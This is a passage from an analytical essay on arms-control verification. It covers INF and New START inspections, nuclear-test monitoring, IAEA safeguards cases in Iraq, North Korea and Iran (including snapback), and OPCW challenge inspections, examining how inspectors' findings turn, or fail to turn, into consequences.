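That happened with a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, and it later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile's range was long enough for the treaty to apply, and in December 2018 it said it would not let the United States inspect the missile (The Moscow Times, *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile at Heart of Nuclear Dispute*, 2018). The joint commission had met about the dispute without resolving it. In February 2019 the United States gave notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended that August, leaving both countries free to build the kinds of missiles that earlier governments had destroyed under it.

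The treaty's inspections had ended on 31 May 2001, although its ban on the missiles was permanent. Even if they had continued, they might well have missed the violation. Short-notice visits covered only sites listed under the treaty, and the inspectors at Votkinsk were watching a plant that assembled ballistic missiles, whereas the 9M729 was a cruise missile. Inspecting a 9M729 might not have settled whether it broke the treaty, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. An inspector could estimate that from the size of the fuel tank, but the American case rested mainly on intelligence about flight tests.

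### New START and inspection from orbit

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. Each side could carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two countries also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when missiles and bombers moved or changed status. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Each government could use this information to check the other's declarations against satellite images and then choose a base to visit.

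New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia refused to readmit inspectors. The United States formally found Russia in breach of the treaty in January 2023. A month later Russia suspended its participation, though it promised to keep to the limits on warheads and launchers. The United States responded by withholding its own notifications. The American finding did not bring the inspectors back, and its only effect was that Russia lost information too.

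New START expired in February 2026. It could not be extended again, and no successor treaty was ready. Three months earlier, Morić and Korda (2025) noted in *Inspections without Inspectors* that no bilateral arms control talks were under way. President Putin had offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, but such a promise does not include inspections. The United States and Russia were still notifying each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

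Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, propose an interim agreement that does without on-site inspections. It would keep New START's limits, restart the notifications and rely on what they call "cooperative technical means". Each side would make its weapons easier for the other's satellites to count, as follows:

- **Silos:** open the doors when a satellite passes over, to show whether there is a missile inside.
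- **Mobile launchers and bombers:** paint individual codes on them, so that analysts can tell them apart from space.
- **Warheads:** count a fixed number for each missile or bomber, or uncover the top of a missile during an agreed satellite pass so that analysts can count the objects that carry its warheads.

The INF Treaty contains a precedent for this idea. Up to six times a year during the treaty's first three years, each side could ask the other to open the roofs of the shelters at a base for longer-range mobile missiles and bring the missiles out on their launchers. The hosts had six hours to comply and had to leave everything on view until 12 hours after the request.

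Morić and Korda's strongest evidence is SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range missiles and bombers that the US Senate never ratified. The United States and the Soviet Union still observed it until 1986, relying on satellites and other intelligence instead of on-site inspections. This suggests that a shared interest in a limit can matter more than on-site inspection, at least for objects as large as silos and submarines.

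The proposal is weaker on warheads. A satellite cannot tell a real warhead from a decoy, so the display would establish only a maximum number. Morić and Korda accept that some uncertainty would remain, but argue that their agreement would be easier to negotiate than one with inspectors and would still reveal a major build-up. That seems reasonable for silos and bombers, but the agreement would still depend on the cooperation of the country being observed. A government that can refuse entry to inspectors can also keep its silo doors shut, leaving the other side with only ordinary satellite images.

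### Sensors that North Korea could not expel

The network that detects nuclear tests depends much less on the cooperation of the state being monitored. Negotiators designed it for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would ban all nuclear explosions. The treaty is not in force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States, China and North Korea, have not done so. A preparatory organisation in Vienna has nevertheless built most of the planned 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

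North Korea has not signed the treaty and has no stations on its territory. It had also expelled the IAEA's inspectors by the time of its first nuclear test in October 2006. Seismic stations around the world still recorded the explosion, and about two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon. Seismic readings alone can show that there was an explosion but not that it was nuclear, so the network also looks for this gas. Stations detected none after the 2009 test, and xenon from the 2013 test was detected in Japan only after 55 days.

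The Security Council responded to every test with a unanimous sanctions resolution:

| Test | Resolution | Days from test to resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718 | 5 |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874 | 18 |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094 | 23 |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270 | 56 |
| 9 September 2016 | 2321 | 82 |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375 | 8 |

The first resolution concentrated on weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. Later ones limited North Korea's coal exports and refined oil imports, and banned its textile exports. North Korea tested again despite the sanctions, and its 2017 explosion was by far the largest. The network detects an explosion only after it has happened, so even an instant response could not have prevented that test. The sanctions could only discourage further tests, and North Korea evidently thought the bomb was worth more than the trade it lost.

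North Korea is also an easy case for the network in one respect, because it announced its tests. The stations gave governments independent evidence that its claims were true and a measure of each explosion's size. Such evidence would matter more if a state tested in secret and denied it. Inspectors could then look for proof on the ground, but only if the treaty were in force and at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council voted for an inspection.

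Host governments can also interrupt the network's data, because the stations are on their territory. In August 2019, several Russian monitoring stations stopped transmitting in the days after an explosion at a Russian missile test site released radiation. Stations in other countries can fill part of such a gap, which gives the network an advantage over inspectors who need one government's permission to enter.

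Sanctions are easier to obstruct than the sensors that detect nuclear tests. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that reported on violations of the North Korea sanctions. The monitoring stations could still detect another test, but the Security Council had lost the experts who told it whether governments were applying the sanctions imposed for earlier ones.

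## How does a nuclear inspector's finding become a consequence?

IAEA inspectors work at a much earlier stage than the sensors that detect nuclear tests. A state may still have only uranium or plutonium, so governments may have time to act on what inspectors find. Two texts set out how a finding at a plant reaches the UN Security Council, Article XII.C of the agency's Statute and the 1972 model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153).

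### From a measurement to the Security Council

Inspectors start the process, but others control most of it. Plain numbers in the table refer to paragraphs of the model agreement, and "the Secretariat" means the agency's staff under its Director General.

| Step | Who acts | What inspectors may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Inspectors check records, material and instruments (74–75) | Operate the plant or direct its staff (87), or go beyond the agreed strategic points on a routine visit (76) |
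| Anomaly | The agency asks the state to clarify its reports (69) | Force the state to answer |
| Assessment | The Secretariat judges whether the state's information is adequate and may seek a special inspection (73, 77) | Enter an additional site without the state's agreement |
| Report | Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes it to the Board (Article XII.C) | Publish the evidence or give it to another government (5) |
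| Finding | The Board decides by majority vote (Articles VI.E and XII.C, 19) | Vote |
| Referral | The Board reports to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly (Article XII.C) | Refer the case themselves |
| Response | The Security Council decides whether to act | Impose or carry out a penalty |

In routine checks, inspectors compare a plant's books with the material in the plant. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, its books should show 105 kg. If the measured stock is 104.6 kg, the agency reports 0.4 kg of "material unaccounted for", together with the margin of error. A small gap doesn't prove that material is missing, because no measurement is exact. Inspectors have an anomaly when the gap is too large to be measurement error, or when samples don't match the operator's account of how the material was made.

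The model agreement also limits how often inspectors can do this. A reactor gets at most one-sixth of one inspector's working year, and the smallest plants get at most one routine inspection a year.

If the state cannot explain an anomaly, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which requires the state's agreement and may cover places and records that routine visits do not. If the state refuses, the Board can decide under paragraph 18 that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay. The state cannot hold up this call by starting a dispute procedure, but it can still keep the inspectors out. If the Board finds under paragraph 19 that the agency is unable to rule out a diversion, the state cannot take that finding to arbitration, but the Board must give it "every reasonable opportunity" to offer reassurance before acting on the finding.

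*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains that the Board may find a breach, demand a remedy and refer the case all at once or in sequence. The IAEA Statute sets no deadline for the referral. In Iran's case, the Board took from June 2025 to September 2026 to refer the case, according to The Express Tribune (2026). A case can also reach the Council without a finding of non-compliance, because Article III.B.4 requires the agency to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence.

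### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In Iraq before 1991 the process never began, because inspectors had no anomaly to report. They visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre twice a year and checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These occupied not much more than a quarter of the site (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). In November 1991 the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the agency's reports had not indicated any significant diversion of safeguarded material (Hansard, 1991). He added that Iraq had still evaded the safeguards.

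After the Gulf War, inspectors with far wider powers found nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported. Some came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of Iraq's phosphate fertiliser industry. They also found that Iraq had built an enrichment plant at Tarmiya, which used huge electromagnets to separate the uranium needed for a bomb, and was planning a duplicate elsewhere. According to a British assessment quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq could have had its first weapon as early as 1993 if the war had not interrupted the work. That was two years sooner than analysts had thought before the war.

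Accounting could not reveal this programme because it detects declared material that goes missing, and Iraq had never declared most of its secret uranium. The model agreement required Iraq to report uranium imports intended for nuclear purposes, so the agency was relying on Iraq to report its own violation. Much of the secret work also took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and that routine inspectors had no right to enter.

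The rules are only part of the explanation, because the model agreement already covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, and the agency could have asked for a special inspection. *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022), published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, blames the agency staff's habit of doing things as they always had. In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, spreads the blame more widely, arguing that governments generally assumed NPT members would keep their promises and so wanted inspectors to check only what states declared.

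Information was scarce too. Thorne recalls years of press speculation about secret work but no hard evidence, and national governments held what little more was known. Baute thinks the agency could have learned a good deal from published sources if it had collected and analysed them. Both accounts come from agency insiders, but they agree that nobody gave inspectors a reason to ask for the other buildings. A power to halt would not have helped the inspectors, because they saw nothing that needed halting.

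### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA made some reforms under its existing agreements. Its Board reaffirmed that special inspections could extend to undeclared places, and the agency began using intelligence from governments. Swipe samples, which can pick up tiny particles of nuclear material from surfaces, became one of its best tools. Other changes needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that a state accepts alongside its safeguards agreement.

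Under the Protocol, states have to give the agency more information, and inspectors can ask to visit more places. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the agency can request access to "any location specified by the Agency" with at least 24 hours' notice, and two hours is enough for certain visits at declared facilities. Inspectors may take environmental samples. They may visit some locations just to check that nothing undeclared is there, without first finding the kind of inconsistency that leads to a special inspection.

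Inspectors have to choose where to look. *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training course from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, quotes a rule that the International Atomic Energy Agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" check the additional information a state declares.

Baute argues that with these rights, inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible for buildings next to ones they already visited, but less convincing for a plant like Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, because inspectors would first have needed a reason to go there. The Protocol improved inspectors' chances of reaching a finding, but it did not speed up the later steps, and the Board and the Security Council kept the same choices about how to respond.

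### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea tested the whole process soon after Iraq had shocked the agency. The country had joined the NPT in December 1985 and had 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but did not do so until April 1992. That was nearly five years late, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), part of a history the agency published.

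In May 1992 North Korea declared its nuclear material. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had chemically separated from damaged reactor fuel rods in a single round of reprocessing in 1990. Inspectors sampled both the plutonium and the leftover waste. If North Korea's account was true, the two should have matched each other and the history of the fuel. By July they plainly did not, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Fischer says the analyses pointed to several rounds of reprocessing, and so to more plutonium than North Korea had declared. The agency could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

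More waste might have answered that question. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures of the kind used to store it, which North Korea had tried to disguise with trees and other camouflage. In September, agency officials briefly visited one of them, a building under military control, but saw only the part above ground. Later information indicated that it had a basement. The officials had gone at North Korea's invitation rather than under the agreement's inspection rules. According to the IAEA Director General, when the agency asked to return and take samples, North Korea replied that sampling would not be "normal" on such a visit. North Korea also objected that the agency was using a third party's information.

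On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, demanded access to both sites under the special inspection rules. The Board declared the access essential and urgent. North Korea cited a military exercise by the United States and South Korea, declared a "state of semi war" and, on 12 March, announced that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board made both of the findings open to it: North Korea was in breach, and the agency could not verify that the country had diverted no material to weapons. It referred the case to the Security Council the same day. In May the Council voted 13–0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, for a resolution that asked North Korea to comply but carried no penalty.

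| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 1992 | North Korea declares its nuclear material | – |
| July 1992 | Inconsistencies emerge | About 2 months |
| 9 February 1993 | Blix demands access to two sites | About 7 months |
| 25 February 1993 | Board calls for access | 16 days |
| 1 April 1993 | Board finds non-compliance and refers the case | 35 days |
| 11 May 1993 | Security Council asks North Korea to comply | 40 days |
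| 21 October 1994 | North Korea agrees to a freeze | 17 months |
| 27 December 2002 | North Korea orders inspectors out | 8 years 2 months |
| 12 February 2003 | Board refers the case again | 47 days |
| 9 April 2003 | Security Council expresses "concern" | 56 days |
| 9 October 2006 | First nuclear test | 3 years 6 months |
| 14 October 2006 | Security Council imposes sanctions | 5 days |

### Eight years of watching a freeze

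North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect. Over the following months it let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals. By December, Blix was telling the Board that such limited checks could no longer provide any meaningful assurance. *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy* gives an American intelligence estimate from about this time that North Korea had separated some 12 kg of plutonium, enough for at least one or two weapons.

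Inspectors wanted to know whether the fuel in North Korea's small reactor was the original load, as the country claimed. If it was not, an earlier load could have supplied undeclared plutonium. In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the reactor in a way that destroyed the best remaining evidence and made the fuel's history almost impossible to reconstruct. On 10 June the Board suspended all technical assistance except medical aid, one of the few penalties it could impose by itself. Three days later North Korea left the agency.

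The United States proposed sanctions that would grow harsher over time, and North Korea repeated its warning that sanctions would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and the talks that followed led to the Agreed Framework in October. Under this deal, North Korea would freeze its reactor, its reprocessing plant, its fuel factory and the construction of two larger reactors. In return, it would receive heavy oil and two modern power reactors worth about $4 billion. The Security Council asked the IAEA to monitor the freeze, and inspectors stayed continuously at the Yongbyon nuclear complex.

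The freeze halted work on two unfinished reactors. Fischer estimates that the smaller one, due for completion in 1995, could have made 40–50 kg of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. The resident inspectors had no power to enforce the freeze, but if North Korea broke it, the United States and its partners could withhold the oil and light-water reactors they had promised. North Korea had faced no comparable loss after the Board's finding in 1993.

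The deal also left a serious gap by putting off inspection of the two suspected waste sites for at least five years. The agency held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea without progress on the main questions. The resident inspectors were watching the plutonium plants, but in October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a separate programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The international consortium behind the reactor project stopped the oil deliveries. On 22 December North Korea began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras, and five days later it ordered the inspectors to leave, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002).

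North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. According to the IAEA chronology of the dispute, the Security Council responded to the second referral only by holding consultations in April, expressing concern and saying it would keep following developments. The freeze had left the reprocessing plant standing, so North Korea could go back to making plutonium once the inspectors were gone. It tested a bomb in October 2006, more than 13 years after the Board's first finding.

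### Did the inspectors fail, or did the governments?

Fischer's account largely favours the inspectors and suggests that the failure lay with the states that had the power to act. The inspectors detected a false declaration from a tiny amount of plutonium within about two months of starting work. The Board backed Blix three days after receiving his report. The Council was reluctant to act, even though its members had promised in January 1992 to take "appropriate measures" in response to any violation the agency reported to them.

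The inspectors showed that North Korea's declaration was false, but they never established how much plutonium the country had. The United States provided the satellite images that revealed the waste sites, and it also made the accusation about uranium enrichment.

On a harsher reading, detection without a ready response helped the violator. About ten months passed between the first inconsistencies and the Council's first resolution, although the agency assumes in its planning that a prepared state could turn used fuel into bomb parts in one to three months. The agency's demand for a special inspection showed North Korea which two buildings mattered but carried no definite penalty for keeping them closed. By the time of the freeze, North Korea had spoiled the evidence in the reactor and gained a valuable bargaining position. American critics complained that the deal rewarded North Korea for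 stopping something it should never have started.

The dates support only part of this criticism. North Korea had probably separated much of its undeclared plutonium before the first inspectors arrived, during the five years when it had no safeguards agreement in force. A faster response in 1993 would have come too late to prevent that. Without the inspectors' samples, North Korea's declaration might have stood, and it could have kept separating plutonium openly under safeguards. The inspectors set off a crisis that led to the freeze, which held up the plutonium programme for eight years.

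The governments therefore bear more of the blame than the inspectors, though they were not simply negligent, because they were weighing sanctions against the risk of a second Korean war. That excuse is weaker after the inspectors were expelled in 2002, because the Security Council did not even condemn North Korea. Giving inspectors the power to order a halt would not have solved the problem at either point. When North Korea cut the seals, the agency had people in the country and had already urged it not to. A legal order from them would still have needed a government to enforce it.

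### Why South Africa was different

South Africa built nuclear weapons in the 1980s. According to a participant's account published by SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm peace research institute, it made seven nuclear explosive devices and had secretly dismantled them all by 1991. In 1993 the government announced what it had done and invited the IAEA to visit every site connected with the programme.

In South Africa, as in North Korea, inspectors had to judge whether a government that had hidden past nuclear work was now declaring everything. South Africa was harder in one respect, because the devices no longer existed and inspectors had not seen anyone take them apart. But its government wanted to be believed, so it had strong reason to open its sites and explain its past, while North Korea wanted to keep the question unanswered.

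Baute lists four conditions for reliable nuclear verification: a technically strong team, political independence, support from member states, and an inspected state that does what the inspectors ask. South Africa met the last condition voluntarily. The agency verified the disarmament but did not cause it, since the government had dismantled its weapons before inviting the inspectors.

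## Do penalties and inspections that start automatically work better?

Governments took years to respond to what inspectors found in North Korea, partly because each step needed a new decision. Negotiators of two other agreements tried to settle some such decisions in advance. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a "snapback" rule, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Snapback restored the sanctions in September 2025 over the objections of Russia and China, but inspectors have still not returned to Iran's enrichment plants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections go ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council votes to stop them, but no government has ever requested one.

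### Who has to win the vote?

Both rules use reverse votes, in which a measure takes effect unless its opponents win a vote to stop it. The table compares them with an ordinary Security Council vote and the World Trade Organization's procedure for trade disputes.

| Decision | If nobody wins a vote | What opponents need |
|---|---|---|
| New UN sanctions (ordinary vote) | No sanctions | One veto, or seven of 15 members withholding support |
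| Snapback of old UN sanctions on Iran | Sanctions return after 30 days | Nine of 15 votes and no veto |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors go in | 31 of 41 Executive Council members, within 12 hours |
| Trade dispute ruling | The ruling takes effect | Every member, including the winner of the case |

In Iran's case, the reverse vote also changed who could use the veto. Under the snapback rule, the Council would vote on a resolution to keep sanctions lifted, and the United States, Britain or France could restore them by vetoing it. Russia and China accepted this in 2015, although it meant they could no longer protect Iran from the old sanctions.

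A reverse vote takes only one decision out of politics, because some government still has to start the procedure and other governments still have to carry out the result. Any government in the deal could start snapback by notifying the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance", whether or not the IAEA had found a breach.

### What inspectors could see under the Iran deal

Iran made the deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union coordinated it. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that before the deal Iran could have made enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in two to three months. The limits were meant to lengthen this breakout time to at least a year.

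Inspectors received more access than the IAEA's ordinary rules provide:

- **Enrichment:** daily access to the main plant at Natanz for 15 years, with instruments that measured enrichment levels continuously.
- **Centrifuges:** surveillance for 20 years of the workshops that made key parts for these machines, which enrich uranium.
- **Uranium supply:** monitoring for 25 years of the concentrate that Iran produced from ore or imported.
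- **Other places:** visits under the Additional Protocol, which Iran agreed to apply before ratifying it.

Unlike the Protocol, the deal also set a deadline for resolving disputes over undeclared sites. If Iran and the agency could not agree within 14 days of a request, a joint commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to advise on a solution. Iran then had three days to carry it out, for a total of 24 days. The commission needed only five votes to adopt its advice, so the United States, its three European allies and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. If Iran still kept inspectors out, any of the governments could treat the refusal as a violation and move towards snapback.

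American critics of the deal argued that 24 days would be enough to clean up a secret site, but that depends on what Iran was hiding. Uranium particles are very hard to remove. In 2003, after months of delay, inspectors sampled a Tehran workshop that Iran had renovated and still found traces of enriched uranium. But computer simulations of a bomb, or tests of its conventional explosives, might leave nothing to find after three weeks.

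The 24-day procedure was never properly tested. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites under the Additional Protocol, and Iran kept inspectors out until late August. The United States had already left the deal by then, so the four remaining Western members of the commission no longer had enough votes to form the required majority by themselves.

### How the access disappeared

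The deal took effect in January 2016. For more than two years, IAEA inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran twice exceeded the 130-tonne ceiling on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, each time by less than a tonne. The Trump administration twice certified Iran's compliance to Congress in 2017. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, arguing that the limits would expire too soon and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. He restored American sanctions, which also drove many foreign companies out of Iran.

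Iran kept to the limits for another year before exceeding them one after another, usually announcing each step. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended the deal's extra access. Two months later it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons designers prefer. Some IAEA cameras kept running for a time, but Iran held the recordings. In November 2021 IAEA Director General Grossi complained that Iran was still keeping the agency out of a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* (2026). In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras after the IAEA's Board criticised it. Inspectors could still measure the uranium at the enrichment plants, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was building.

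Snapback was available throughout these years. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, but nearly all the other Council members replied that a country that had left the deal could not invoke its rules. The Council's president took no action and the UN did not restore the sanctions. Nobody seriously doubted then that Britain, France and Germany had the right to start snapback, but they held back because they hoped to revive the deal and feared that Iran would expel the inspectors or leave the NPT. They could not wait indefinitely, because the rule was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

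### From a finding to a war

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | IAEA Board finds Iran in non-compliance; Iran declares a new enrichment plant at Isfahan |
| 13 June | Israel begins bombing Iran |
| 22 June | The United States bombs three nuclear sites |
| Late June | Iran's parliament passes a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 28 August | Britain, France and Germany start the 30-day snapback period |
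| 9 September | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections |
| 19 September | A resolution to keep sanctions lifted gets four votes in the Security Council |
| 28 September | UN sanctions return |
| 20 November | Board demands information on Iran's uranium; Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | A new war begins |
| June 2026 | The United States and Iran sign a memorandum and plan 60 days of talks |
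| 9 September 2026 | Board refers Iran to the Security Council |
| 27 October 2026 | Security Council meets on the referral |
| 1 December 2026 | Trump rules out seeking an agreement |

The Board's finding in June 2025 concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). Israel's prime minister said he had ordered preparations months earlier, so the finding at most gave Israel a better public case for the attack.

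The bombing directly prevented one inspection. Inspectors had planned to visit the new Isfahan plant on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Seventeen months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

The larger gap concerns the uranium itself. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. It contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, which would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, counting one bomb for each 25 kg, the agency's "significant quantity". ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) describes monthly checks of such material as normal, but inspectors have been unable to make them since the bombing began. The estimate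 therefore doesn't account for any uranium that Iran may since have moved, lost under rubble or processed.

The June 2026 memorandum briefly seemed likely to let the inspectors back in. Grossi argued that Iran could not comply with it without giving inspectors access, and he wanted them to check first whether the agency's seals were intact. But two days earlier Iran's deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to admit them, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Iran's position was that the key sites would stay closed until a final deal had lifted sanctions.

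That deal did not come, and in its report of 1 September the IAEA noted Iran's "continued refusal to engage the Agency". Eight days later the Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) adds that the United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that week and Iran had struck American targets in Jordan.

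Inspectors are still waiting to return to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Grossi told the Board in November that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. The United States and its European allies accused Iran of "stonewalling". On 1 December Trump said the United States was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran, according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026). This makes an early return less likely, since Iran has tied access to an agreement with Washington.

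### Did snapback deter, punish or backfire?

The Security Council dealt with Iran under both kinds of vote within about a year. In September 2025 the resolution to keep sanctions lifted needed nine votes and got four, with nine against, so the sanctions returned. Those nine members could not have imposed the same sanctions by an ordinary vote, because Russia and China would have vetoed them. A year later the Board referred the case to the Council, where the ordinary voting rules applied. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the referral largely symbolic, because Russia and China could veto any sanctions. At the October meeting, Grossi could only urge Iran to admit his inspectors.

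The reverse vote overcame the veto, but only for the decision it covered. Russia and China insist that the 2015 deal ended all UN measures against Iran. A panel of experts was supposed to report violations of the sanctions, but the Council never appointed one because appointments need consensus. On 17 September 2026, 11 members supported extending the monitoring mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

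China and Russia had already obstructed the committee that oversees the sanctions on Iran (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). The dispute also spread to other Security Council business, and by August 2026 the Council had still not agreed who would lead its committees that year (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). The United States has since proposed a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. Such a body could collect evidence, but it could not make China or Russia apply sanctions they regard as void.

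Snapback probably added less punishment than its designers had hoped. American sanctions had already cut Iran off from much of the world's banking system, and China, which buys most of Iran's oil, rejected the UN measures. Britain and the EU did restore their own sanctions, and Iran's currency fell to a record low, though nobody can cleanly separate the effects of snapback from those of two wars.

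The threat of UN sanctions was a poor deterrent after 2018. Iran complied while it had sanctions relief to lose, which is consistent with deterrence but also with Iran liking the bargain. Once the United States had taken most of that relief away, the threat did not stop Iran from enriching uranium to 60%. The Europeans' hesitation weakened the threat further. The reverse vote made a response nearly certain once somebody asked for it, but Iran had seen years pass without a request from anyone whose right to ask was accepted.

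The threat became more useful for bargaining as the deadline approached. Britain, France and Germany offered to delay snapback by up to six months if Iran reopened talks with Washington, restored inspectors' access and accounted for its uranium. Iran did not meet these conditions, but it signed the Cairo agreement during the 30-day period. The deadline is the most likely reason it signed. The agreement set out procedures for entering the bombed sites but no date, so it is hard to say how much access it would have produced.

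The order of events mostly suggests that snapback did not cause the inspectors to lose access. Iran ended the deal's special access in 2021 and suspended cooperation in June 2025, two months before the Europeans triggered snapback. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran attributed the suspension to the agency's failure to condemn the Israeli and American attacks, and to related safety concerns. Snapback may have caused a smaller loss by removing the chance to build on the Cairo agreement. Iranian officials had warned that the return of sanctions would end that agreement, though Iran formally cancelled it only after another Board resolution in November.

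*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports the argument of Iran's ambassador to the IAEA that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect. He has a point about the enrichment plants, where inspectors were still measuring uranium until the bombing. His argument does not work for the centrifuge workshops, which Iran had closed to inspectors years earlier. The bombing also does not explain 17 months without a proper account of the uranium, which Iran could give without letting anyone into a damaged tunnel.

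Iran also says it fears that the agency would pass secrets to the countries that bombed it. An automatic penalty does not reduce that fear. The conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe is rarely so severe, because whoever knows where the remaining uranium is can guard it or bomb it. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran's president said in September that his country would accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. Such an agreement would now also have to remove UN sanctions.

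### The inspection nobody has requested

Challenge inspections were meant to deal with chemical weapons at sites a state had not declared. A government that suspects a breach names the site and sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it requires the votes of 31 of the Council's 41 members, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 abstain or support the request. The accuser and the accused may not vote. No member state may refuse the inspection altogether.

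The hosts do have ways to protect themselves. They receive at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and can take up to 108 hours after it lands to let it into the site. Inspectors may watch the exits in the meantime. Once inside, they have 84 hours unless the hosts agree to more. They work under managed access, which means entry within agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The hosts may put away papers, cover equipment, switch off computers or ask inspectors to pick a sample of rooms at random. In return, the hosts must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden items have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

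No member has requested an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, even though members have accused one another of secret weapons programmes many times. The accuser risks a lot by requesting one. It must make a formal accusation, may have to reveal intelligence sources, and cannot be sure that any evidence will still be at the site five days later. An inspection that finds nothing helps the accused government, even if that government is guilty. The Executive Council also reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and can make it pay part of the cost.

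American officials experienced something like this in 1993, before the convention was in force. They accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China demanded an apology, and the episode became a lasting embarrassment for American intelligence.

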